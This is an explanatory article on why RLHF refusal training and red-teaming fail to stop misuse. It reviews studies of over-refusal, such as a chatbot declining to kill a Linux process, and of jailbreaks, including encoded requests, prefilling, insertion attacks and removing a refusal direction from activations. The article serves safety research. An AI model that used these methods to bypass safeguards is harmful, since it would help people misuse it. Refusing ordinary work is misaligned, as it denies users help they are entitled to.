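# Limits of RLHF and red-teaming as safeguards against misuse of language models

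## What are refusal training and red-teaming supposed to do?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will attempt almost any task a user describes, including some that would help the user hurt people. Developers therefore train them to decline harmful requests. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Developers also attack their own models to find requests that get past the training, a practice they call red-teaming.

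Refusal training and red-teaming both aim to reduce misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm, and it does not cover accidents. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) likewise separates malicious use from false information and from biased or toxic text. Getting a chatbot to help plan a chemical attack is therefore misuse, while following its mistaken medical advice is not, even though it may cause harm.

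Models sometimes refuse harmless requests. On a Linux computer, a "process" is a running program, and "kill" is the ordinary word for stopping one. *Mistral 7B* (2023) shows how two chatbots replied when asked how to kill a Linux process. Mistral's model explained the command, but Meta's Llama 2 declined, saying it is "not appropriate or ethical to intentionally harm or terminate processes". This mistake still occurs. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a model that had first been given examples of flat refusals would not help kill a Python process.

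In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how much a single word affects refusals in eight fairly small models. They took harmless requests that a model tended to refuse and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed them by at most 2 points, so rewording alone does not explain the drop. The models sometimes refused one version of a request and answered another that asked for the same thing.

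Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal, and it is mostly a nuisance. The worry is that the same dependence on wording also lets harmful requests through. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if an adversary reframes the request or adds text to it. Some researchers regard this as an ordinary defect that more training and some outside filters can reduce to an acceptable level. Others think it comes from training a model on its outputs alone, and that a sturdier safeguard has to act on what happens inside the model.

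### From predicting text to refusing

To build a language model, a developer first takes a very large body of text, much of it from the open internet, and adjusts a network until it assigns high probability to each next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) given the tokens before it. Ji and colleagues say the text often amounts to hundreds of terabytes, so much that developers do not know everything in it. Nothing in this stage separates good requests from bad ones, and the network is trained to predict dangerous instructions in the same way as any other text.

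Post-training then shapes how the model responds to users. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps OpenAI applied to GPT-3. The datasets are small by today's standards, but the sequence of steps is still the clearest introduction to the subject.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts to imitate those answers. To teach refusals at this stage, a developer adds harmful requests paired with written refusals.

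Comparing answers is quicker than writing them, so the contractors next ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. The developers then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The difference between two answers' scores gives the odds that a person would prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means that about 88 people in 100 would choose the higher-scoring answer. The scores only roughly approximate human judgement. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they had not seen about 70% of the time.

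Reinforcement learning comes last. The model answers a further set of prompts (31,000 in this case), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers had first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its roots further back, to economics, philosophy and optimal control. In its common form the training maximises this quantity:

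E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is the model's answer. The model in training is π (pi), treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. The reward model's score is r(x, y), and E is the average over prompts and answers. The starting model, π₀, is a frozen copy of the model made after supervised fine-tuning. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from that copy. It is the average, over the answers the new model might give, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, with each answer weighted by its new probability. D is zero if the two models agree everywhere. The developer chooses β (beta), a positive number that sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the copy.

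The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, training tends to find odd answers that score well but that no person would like. The penalty also limits how far training can reduce harmful answers. For a given prompt, the model that maximises the expression gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is one. Suppose the starting model helps with a harmful request 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time, the refusal scores 5 points higher, and β is 1. After ideal training, the model still helps about 2.6% of the time. A smaller β or a larger gap in score shrinks that share, and in practice it can become negligible, but no finite gap brings it to zero. Real training only approximates this ideal. It also uses a limited set of prompts, and how the model responds to a request unlike any of them depends on how well the training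 generalises.

RLHF does not by itself favour caution. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors prioritise helpfulness during training, even when a user's request was potentially harmful, and prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Refusal training uses the same method with different preferences, so that a refusal scores higher than a dangerous answer. Someone has to decide which answers count as dangerous, and in its early work on such training Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) criticises Anthropic for leaving the standard so loose.

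### Why an ability can outlast the training that hides it

Post-training mostly changes which of a model's existing abilities it displays. The models that Ouyang and colleagues trained could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although both kinds of task were very rare in the fine-tuning data, which was more than 96% English. These abilities must have come largely from pretraining. GPT-3 had them too, but it needed more careful prompting to display them.

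Refusal training has the reverse aim of stopping a model from showing an ability. The objective above rewards refusals but has no term for forgetting. A model earns the same score whether it has lost the knowledge needed for a harmful answer or still has it and refuses to use it. The penalty for moving away from π₀ favours whichever solution changes the model's other answers least.

RLHF does sometimes weaken a model's abilities. The same team found that it made their models worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. They treated this as damage and largely repaired it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in. A developer who wants a generally capable model has good reason to do the same, and the repair preserves knowledge indiscriminately.

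The more direct remedy is to keep the model from learning the knowledge by removing harmful material from its initial training text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, find this promising for complex harms such as weapons development, but less so for simple ones such as offensive text. Finding every harmful document in such a large collection is hard, and some knowledge, such as how to write code, is useful to both attackers and ordinary customers.

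### Weights and activations

Arguments about a model's internals concern two sets of numbers, its weights and its activations. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed for every user and prompt. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a text, so they differ with every text and exist only during that processing. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer uses the weights to compute a new list from the previous one. The last list determines the probabilities for the next token.

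An activation is a list of numbers, so researchers can treat it as a point in a high-dimensional space, and the difference between two points as a direction. They can compute a direction from examples and add it to the activations while the model runs. Zhang and colleagues did this in all eight of their models, and could both raise and lower refusals in each. They computed the direction as the average difference between the activations for prompts ending in a harm-related word and those for the same prompts ending in a neutral word. In the model they studied most closely, adding half of that difference while it processed 256 harmless prompts raised refusals by about 6 percentage points. The effect is modest, but it shows that one can alter whether a model refuses without changing the prompt or the weights.

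### What red-teaming is for

The term "red-teaming" comes from military and security exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Red-teaming a language model means acting as an attacker and trying to make the model fail, often by looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a memo from September 2022, gives red-teaming two purposes. It uncovers specific weaknesses, so that developers know what to fix first, and it produces a record of attacks that they can use as data for training safer models.

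For that study, participants tried to draw offensive or harmful replies from four types of model, each in three sizes, and rated their own success. Grouping the attacks by topic showed where the models were weak. Attacks seeking misinformation, for example, succeeded more than attacks about digital piracy. The company released about 40,000 of the attacks for others to study. Models that used red-team data gave less harmful replies than models that did not. Larger models trained with RLHF were harder to attack than smaller ones, while size made little difference for the other types.

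This is evidence that the training has some effect, but it covers only the attacks those participants thought of, against models far weaker than current ones. Training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, called adversarial training, is now standard practice. Bengio and colleagues report that it improved during 2025, while attackers kept finding new methods that worked.

### Three kinds of access

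How well a safeguard works depends on what the attacker can access. A chat user can send text and read the reply. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls any filters on prompts and answers, the logs, and whether the account stays open. To misuse the model, the user has to find wording that gets past both the model and these controls.

Some business customers can also fine-tune a model by submitting their own training examples, which the developer's system uses to train a copy of it. This lets them change the copy's weights without seeing them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that such customers could train the model on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often. The developer can still inspect the submitted examples and filter the altered model's output. In its commentary on the institute's guidance, the Federation of American Scientists welcomed the frank statement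 that fine-tuning access "can significantly limit options to prevent jailbreaking".

A person who has a model's weights is under no such supervision. They can run the model on their own machines without any filters, read or edit its activations, and retrain it as they like. Thieves could do the same with a closed model if they stole its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model from the day of release, and the developer is unlikely to be able to recall the copies. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

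A filter on the developer's servers may therefore stop most chat users but not someone with a downloaded copy. The downloaded copy does include the refusal training, but having the weights also gives that person the means to undo it.

### The opposing claims

The case for internal control starts from what RLHF rewards. The reward model scores finished answers, so training can reward any change that produces refusals on the training prompts, including a shallow one that affects little more than how an answer begins. The computation that would have written the harmful answer may still be there, and a wording that does not trigger the refusal could still activate it. Supporters of internal control want to act on that computation directly. Circuit breakers, the best-known proposal, train a model to redirect the activations behind harmful output. Probes, small classifiers that read activations,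 leave the model unchanged and flag signs of harmful output. A harmful request can be worded in many ways, but if every wording has to produce similar activations before the model can write the harmful answer, a defender can target those activations instead of trying to foresee every wording.

Defenders of the ordinary methods reply that no single safeguard has to be perfect. Developers increasingly practise defence in depth, combining refusal training with filters and monitoring after release so that an attacker has to defeat every layer. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past a filter built on similar lines. The evidence up to 2025 is mixed. Bengio and colleagues compiled developers' own figures for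 models released up to July of that year. These show a falling success rate for prompt injection, the use of inputs designed to circumvent a model's safeguards, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

Sceptics of internal control argue that it may fail for the same reason as refusal training. Circuit breakers and probes also learn from a finite set of chosen examples. If harmful answers can arise from activations unlike those in the examples, an attacker who studies the defence can search for inputs that produce such activations. Experiments can settle how common these inputs are, provided that attackers may adapt to each defence and the comparison counts over-refusal, since a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing every request.

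Other critics think the whole debate is too narrow. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues call RLHF "woefully insufficient" for safety, and they would not expect an internal method to fix it. They draw on system safety, the engineering discipline that studies accidents in aircraft and industrial plants. Its premise is that software design cannot make a system safe without attention to who uses it and under what institutions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which starts from more practical concerns, observes that many serious harms also need equipment, materials and distribution, and that existing controls on dangerous materials may affect the real risk more than anything about the model.

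## Why does a model trained to refuse still give harmful answers?

Refusal training works well on plainly worded requests but can fail when someone uses a jailbreak attack. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests, and it gave a harmful answer to only one. The requests came from red-teaming at OpenAI and Anthropic, so both developers could have trained against them. The researchers then tried 28 different attacks on each request. GPT-4 answered every request under at least one attack, and so did Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The researchers counted any on-topic answer without checking its accuracy, so the results show how often refusal failed, not how dangerous the answers were.

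Both models are now several generations old, but researchers still build on the two explanations that the paper gives for their failures.

### Competing objectives

Training teaches a chatbot to continue text plausibly, do what the user asks and decline harmful requests. A prompt can set these goals against each other, a conflict that Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. An attacker might add harmless-looking rules about the form of the reply that any ordinary refusal would break. A model that has learned to follow harmless instructions will tend to follow these too. Once a reply has begun in a willing tone, an abrupt refusal is an unlikely continuation.

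To check whether the conflict mattered, the researchers compared these attacks with near-copies that lacked it. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 7 of the 32 requests when the prompt asked it to start with a willing opening, and to 2 when the prompt asked for a plain greeting. Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal led to 8 harmful answers, and the reversed rules led to none. Extra text alone was therefore not enough to make the attacks work. The numbers are small, though, and the willing opening never worked on Claude v1.3.

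### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. A model may learn from the internet to read an obscure text encoding, while all its examples of refusals are in ordinary prose. It may then answer a harmful request written in that encoding, even though it would refuse the same request in ordinary prose. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

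GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of encoded requests, and Claude v1.3 to 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, and 91% of its replies were too unclear to count, apparently because it could not follow the encoding. Greater ability made models more vulnerable to this attack. GPT-4 resisted other attacks better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. For example, one role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of those to GPT-4.

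Attacks that exploited both weaknesses worked best. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, and on 93% of another 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea by combining attacks that a model resists individually.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not fix either problem. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play, refused every role-play attack and even a harmless request in the same form, but other attacks still worked on it. The researchers also pointed to the training objective. RLHF penalises movement away from the starting model, and OpenAI's published version adds a reward for predicting ordinary text, so refusing always competes with other goals. They argued that a safeguard has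 to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, since a filter must be able to decode a message to judge it.

The evidence for this diagnosis is indirect, as the paper acknowledges, because the researchers could not see how either company had trained its models. Encoded requests succeeded, as mismatched generalisation predicts, but no outsider could check how many such requests the refusal training had included. The argument about the objective is weaker because it establishes that there is a trade-off but not how much safety is lost.

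### Teaching a model the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes jailbreaks partly to two features of earlier training. Models had to answer immediately, without working through difficult cases. They also had to infer the rules from labelled examples, because the training never included the rules.

OpenAI's remedy applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI starts with a model trained only to be helpful. It gives this model prompts with the relevant safety policy, and collects the answers along with chains of thought that refer to the policy. It then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the policy unaided. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the policy. People write the policies, but they don't have to write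 or label the answers.

OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro without refusing more harmless requests. In one published example, a user encodes a request for help in hiding payments from the police. o1 decodes the request in its chain of thought, identifies the trick and refuses. GPT-4 had often failed against attacks of this kind. The example suggests that reasoning can narrow the mismatch because a model that first puts a strange input into plain words can then draw on refusal training that covers plain words. However, one example cannot show how often this happens, and a benchmark of existing jailbreaks does not include attacks revised to target the new model.

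### Grading the answer instead of the request

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to either answer a request or refuse it, so the model's response depends heavily on how malicious the request sounds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model also trained with deliberative alignment. When two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, o3 refused the one that sounded more malicious and answered the other in full.

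Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to reward safe completions. One score, s, measures how well an answer keeps to the safety policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a reply's reward is its helpfulness score, h, multiplied by its safety score, s. A full set of dangerous instructions with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, while a reply that withholds the dangerous details but offers safe general information might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, and earn 0.6. Training therefore favors that kind of reply to a doubtful request over full help or a flat refusal. Multiplying the scores also removes one form of competition between the objectives, because a very helpful answer can't make up for a serious violation, as it could if the scores were added.

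Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The two versions were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, except that the safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity. The reasoning version of GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

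The failures also became less severe. An automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Human reviewers, using their own judgement rather than OpenAI's policy, rated 87% of answers from the smaller model's refusal-trained version as safe, compared with 90% from its safe-completion version.

That gain is modest, and it was measured on ordinary traffic, not against an attacker who keeps revising a request. The method also depends on the reward model recognising harm in whatever form an answer takes. If an answer comes in an encoding that the reward model has not learned to judge, the reward model has the same mismatch.

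### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines where in a reply refusal training takes effect. The researchers compared two small open-weight chatbots, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with the pretrained models they were built from. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer and fed the answer, one token at a time, to both the chatbot and its pretrained version. At each token, they measured how much the two models' next-token predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also serves as the penalty in RLHF.

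The divergence between the chatbot's and the pretrained model's predictions was high for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer had started, the chatbot predicted the rest of it much as the pretrained model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

The chance that a model gives a complete harmful answer is the chance of the answer's first token multiplied by the chance of the rest given that token. If training reduces the chance of the first token to zero, the product is zero, even if the chance of the rest is still 1. A test that sends requests and reads the replies will then find nothing wrong.

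A few tokens are enough because a refusal, once begun, mostly continues. The Llama chatbot opened with one of two stock phrases in 96% of its replies to the harmful requests. Starting the pretrained Llama model's reply with a stock refusal cut its rate of harmful answers from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The pretrained Gemma model's rate fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. Neither model had been trained to refuse, so both had learned from pretraining that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

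Standard training methods do little to teach a model to refuse after the opening words of a reply. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example replies, and nobody naturally writes one that starts explaining a crime and then breaks off to refuse. RLHF scores replies that the model itself produces. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening during training, so the reward rarely affects what would come after one.

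An attacker who can write the start of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling, can therefore skip the part that training changed. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and some developers have offered it in their interfaces. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chatbot continued the harmful answer 42% of the time, and with forty tokens it did so 57% of the time. A chat user cannot write the reply directly but can look for wording that makes the model more likely to start by complying, as Wei and colleagues did. Competing objectives help to explain why such wording gets the model to start complying, and shallow alignment explains why it then tends to continue.

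The repair that Qi and colleagues tried was to supply the missing examples. They wrote 256 training items in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, with the turn coming at up to 100 tokens. In half of the training draws the refusal came at once, as usual. They mixed in harmless requests, with the chatbot's own earlier answers, so that it would keep its other behaviour. After further fine-tuning on this material, the Llama chatbot's predictions differed from the pretrained model's well into a harmful answer, and attacks succeeded less often:

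| Attack on the Llama chatbot | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling with 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding computer-optimised text to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling replies under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Changing the depth of the training changed how well the attacks worked, which is stronger evidence that depth matters than a correlation would be. Attacks using optimised text still succeeded about half as often as before, so depth cannot be the whole explanation.

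### Why training changes the opening most

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the shallowness. It starts from autoregressive consistency, its term for the tendency of a model that predicts one token at a time to continue in the direction its text has already taken.

Supervised fine-tuning raises the model's score for each token in the training example by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. Suppose a pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a word in the middle of the same refusal a probability of 0.99. The correction to the first word is then 95 times as large. Almost all the learning happens at the start of the refusal, because the model could already complete the rest.

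Lyu and colleagues formalise this as a theorem. If the pretrained model is nearly certain of each token after some position, and the training steps are small enough, training barely changes its predictions after that position. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The explanation from Qi and colleagues is still the relevant one for reinforcement learning, which the proof does not cover.

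The theorem's main assumption holds only loosely. In the two Llama models the researchers measured, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for open-ended prose, where many words would do, but it is far from near-certainty, so later tokens still receive a sizeable correction. The theorem identifies a pressure towards shallow training but doesn't show that this pressure explains everything Qi and colleagues saw.

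If a model tends to continue in whatever direction its text has taken (autoregressive consistency), a harmful phrase should be able to turn a reply harmful at any point, even after a long refusal. Depth alone does not predict this. Lyu and colleagues tested the prediction by inserting a short piece of a harmful answer at a random place in a refusal and letting the model continue. The insertions succeeded more than 75% of the time against two small chatbots.

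They also repeated Qi and colleagues' repair on the Llama chatbot. Attacks that prefilled 25 tokens then succeeded only 4% of the time, but inserting 25 tokens later in the answer still worked 18% of the time, and inserting 100 tokens worked 34% of the time. The chatbot had learned to recover from harmful text more reliably when it came at the start of the answer.

Lyu and colleagues then borrowed from adversarial training, teaching the model to recover from an insertion at whichever point in a refusal it was most dangerous. Insertions then succeeded only 3% to 6% of the time, and the training worked about as well against prefilling as the earlier repair. The success rate of computer-optimised additions to the request fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. That last test compared the model only with the original chatbot, so some of the gain may have come from extra safety training of any kind.

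### Attempts to train deeper

Other projects in 2026 also tried to make refusals last further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a staged form of training and compares it with standard DPO. Across three models, staged training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. The difference persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens, where suppression averaged 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO. This suggests that how a developer organises training can affect how far into a reply its effect lasts.

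Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, looked for the cause in the model's activations. They trained a probe to tell harmful requests from safe ones at the moment a Llama chatbot finished reading the request, and it was right more than 98% of the time. When they forced the chatbot to begin its reply by agreeing to help, the probe's accuracy fell to about chance. They concluded that the model's internal signal of harmful intent fades as the reply goes on.

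A probe fitted to detect harmfulness at one position in a reply can fail at another because the signal has changed form, even if the information is still there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmfulness becomes easier to detect as a harmful reply gets longer, if one inserts the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and reads the activations there. The signal is much weaker at the reply's ordinary tokens. So the model may still represent the harm in a form that has little effect on what it writes next.

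Zhou and colleagues acted on their diagnosis by using reinforcement learning on replies that already began harmfully, with a penalty that grew as harmful content accumulated. This cut the success rate of prefilling, the attack that prompted the training, from 27% to 0% against the Llama chatbot. Attacks that disguise the request were harder to stop. The success rate fell from 80% to 26% for one that wraps the request in code, and from 24% to 12% for one in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. Some of the "before" figures come from other papers, so the conditions may not match exactly.

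A similar split appears in tests of Fang, Luo and colleagues' *SafeThinker* (2026), a system that uses a classifier to sort requests by risk. Obvious threats get a fixed refusal. Requests that look harmless go to a copy of the model with the recovery training that Qi and colleagues devised, and the original and the copy answer doubtful ones together. Without a defence, prefilling succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot 69–82% of the time. The full system cut this to 3–6%, and the copy alone cut it to 0.6%. But the full system did better against an attack that hides the request inside nested fiction. That attack succeeded 6.6% of the time against the copy alone and never against the full system. Recovery training deals with replies that have started badly, but it protects less completely against requests that the model does not treat as harmful in the first place.

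### Lowering a probability without removing it

Suppose refusal training went perfectly, with a good reward model and no shortcuts. Harmful answers would still keep some probability, as the previous section's formula for the ideal model implies. To derive that formula, start from the RLHF objective for a single prompt:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

where both sums run over every possible answer y. To find the best π, define a new distribution

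π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

in which Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[ π*(y) / π₀(y) ] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β D( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence D is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same. The objective is therefore greatest when π equals π*.

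Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a harmful one and a refusal, and the starting model gives them equally often. If the refusal's reward is 5β higher, the odds on the harmful answer become e^(−5) to 1, a probability of about 0.7%. If the same request is worded in an unfamiliar way, and the reward model distinguishes the two answers less clearly and scores the refusal only 0.5β higher, the probability of the harmful answer is about 38%. The starting model is the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the smaller difference in reward.

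Even at the lower rate of 0.7% per try, an attacker who made a hundred independent tries would get at least one harmful answer about half the time.

Real training only approximates this ideal, and how a model responds to an unfamiliar prompt depends on how well its refusals generalise. Many systems also favour the most probable tokens when generating text, which can prevent an answer with a 0.7% probability from ever appearing.

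A probability above zero does not prove much by itself, because language models turn their scores into probabilities with a function that never gives exactly zero. Even a model that had read no chemistry would assign some minute probability to a correct set of instructions for making a poison. The probability that remains after refusal training matters only if it is large enough for someone to get a harmful answer.

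*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) argues that if training reduces a behaviour without eliminating it, an attacker can bring it back with a long enough prompt. This follows from treating a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, a well-behaved one and an ill-behaved one with a small weight. Each prompt sentence that is more typical of the ill-behaved source increases that source's weight. Suppose the weight starts at one in a million, and each sentence is three times as likely to come from the ill-behaved source as from the other. After 13 sentences the ill-behaved source is more probable by about 1.6 to 1, and after 17 sentences by about 129 to 1.

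The theorem assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture and that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. A developer can still limit the length of prompts or filter them. The proof also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that anyone could find it in a reasonable time.

### Measuring what a refusal hides

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) try to measure the remaining probability of harmful answers directly. They define harmful reachability as the total probability of all harmful continuations a model could produce from a prompt within a set number of tokens. There are far too many continuations to compute, so they follow only the most probable ones. In the main setting, they keep at most two options per token for eight tokens, which gives up to 256 openings. Another language model judges which of these are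 harmful.

They measured harmful reachability in four small open-weight chatbots, using 100 harmful requests. When each chatbot always chose its most probable next token, none gave a harmful answer, so a standard test would have rated them equally safe. But their harmful reachability ranged from 0.2% for a Llama model to 21% for a Mistral model. They also put 30 of the requests into 18 known jailbreak formats and drew 100 replies to each version. Versions with higher reachability tended to produce harmful replies more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 across the four models.

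Eight tokens are too few to contain usable instructions, so the figure mostly reflects how likely a model is to begin complying. It also depends on what the judging model counts as harmful. A low figure for plain requests doesn't guarantee a low one for disguised requests, because suppressing a harmful answer to one phrasing can do little to suppress it for others. Two Qwen models had a reachability of only 0.4% on the plain requests, but it rose to about 91% with the most effective of the 18 formats, higher than the Mistral model's 78%.

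Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small chatbots to reason about safety policies, using chains of thought from stronger models. They then looked for traces of each original model in the unsafe answers that remained. When a chatbot gave an unsafe answer, its predictions and activations tended to be closer to the original model's than when it gave a safe one. Many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones in more than half of eight new attempts.

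The researchers used this to choose between answers, drawing eight and keeping the one whose activations differed most from the earlier model's. This reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but scores fell by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a test of general knowledge. The result fits the view that training covers up old behaviour without erasing it, but it is not conclusive. The new training taught the model to give safe answers, so one would expect those answers to differ more from the old model's even if training had erased the old behaviour.

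### Is RLHF itself at fault?

Shallow alignment is the explanation with the most direct evidence, but it is also the weakest objection to RLHF as a method. Measuring it requires a model's probabilities before and after safety training, so the evidence comes from small open-weight models, some of them from 2023. Training those models on a few hundred unusual examples removed most of their vulnerability to prefilling, and Zhou and colleagues removed it entirely with reinforcement learning. The vulnerability came from the usual practice of starting every training answer with no text already written.

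Researchers mostly infer competing objectives from which attacks succeed. Some competition between objectives is unavoidable in a model that has to be useful, but the safe-completion experiments indicate that developers can reduce its effects by changing what they reward.

Mismatched generalisation is also an inferred explanation, but the pattern that suggests it keeps recurring. Training that stops almost all prefilling attacks still lets a quarter of code-wrapped requests succeed, and chatbots that refuse every plain request can fail badly on the same requests in another format. Any method that learns from examples can have this problem. RLHF has the added difficulty that it can correct only the harmful answers that appear during training, so its results depend heavily on how well the developer finds the prompts that produce such answers.

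## What does safety training change inside a model?

Post-training could make a model refuse by adding a thin gate that blocks harmful answers but leaves the ability to write them untouched, or by reorganising the model so that the ability itself works differently. The shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues measured suggests a gate, but their evidence came from token probabilities, and very different networks can produce the same probabilities. To tell the two apart, researchers have to alter a model's activations or weights and see which behaviours change.

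Two studies from 2024 examined what safety training changes inside a model, and both seemed to find a mechanism that controls whether the model answers a request. One traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, and the other traced it to a small share of a model's weights.

### A direction for refusal

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what a direction is. Suppose a model's activations average (4, 3) over a set of harmful requests and (1, −1) over a set of harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5 that points from the harmless average to the harmful one. Dividing it by its length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score along this direction is its first number times 0.6 plus its second number times 0.8. The harmful average scores 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, and the harmless average scores −0.2. A new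 request with the activation (2, 1) scores 2.0, a little less than halfway from the harmless average to the harmful one.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. They studied 13 open-weight chatbots with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They compared activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find candidate directions, then kept the one that best controlled refusal in each model. Removing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, as when a Gemma chatbot declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

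On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction raised the attack success rate against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot from 7% to 79%. The models kept most of their other abilities, as one would expect if refusal were a gate. With the direction removed from a Llama 2 chatbot of the same size, attacks succeeded 80% of the time without Meta's default instructions in front of each request but only 23% of the time with them, so refusal in that model did not depend on the direction alone.

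### Several directions, one effect

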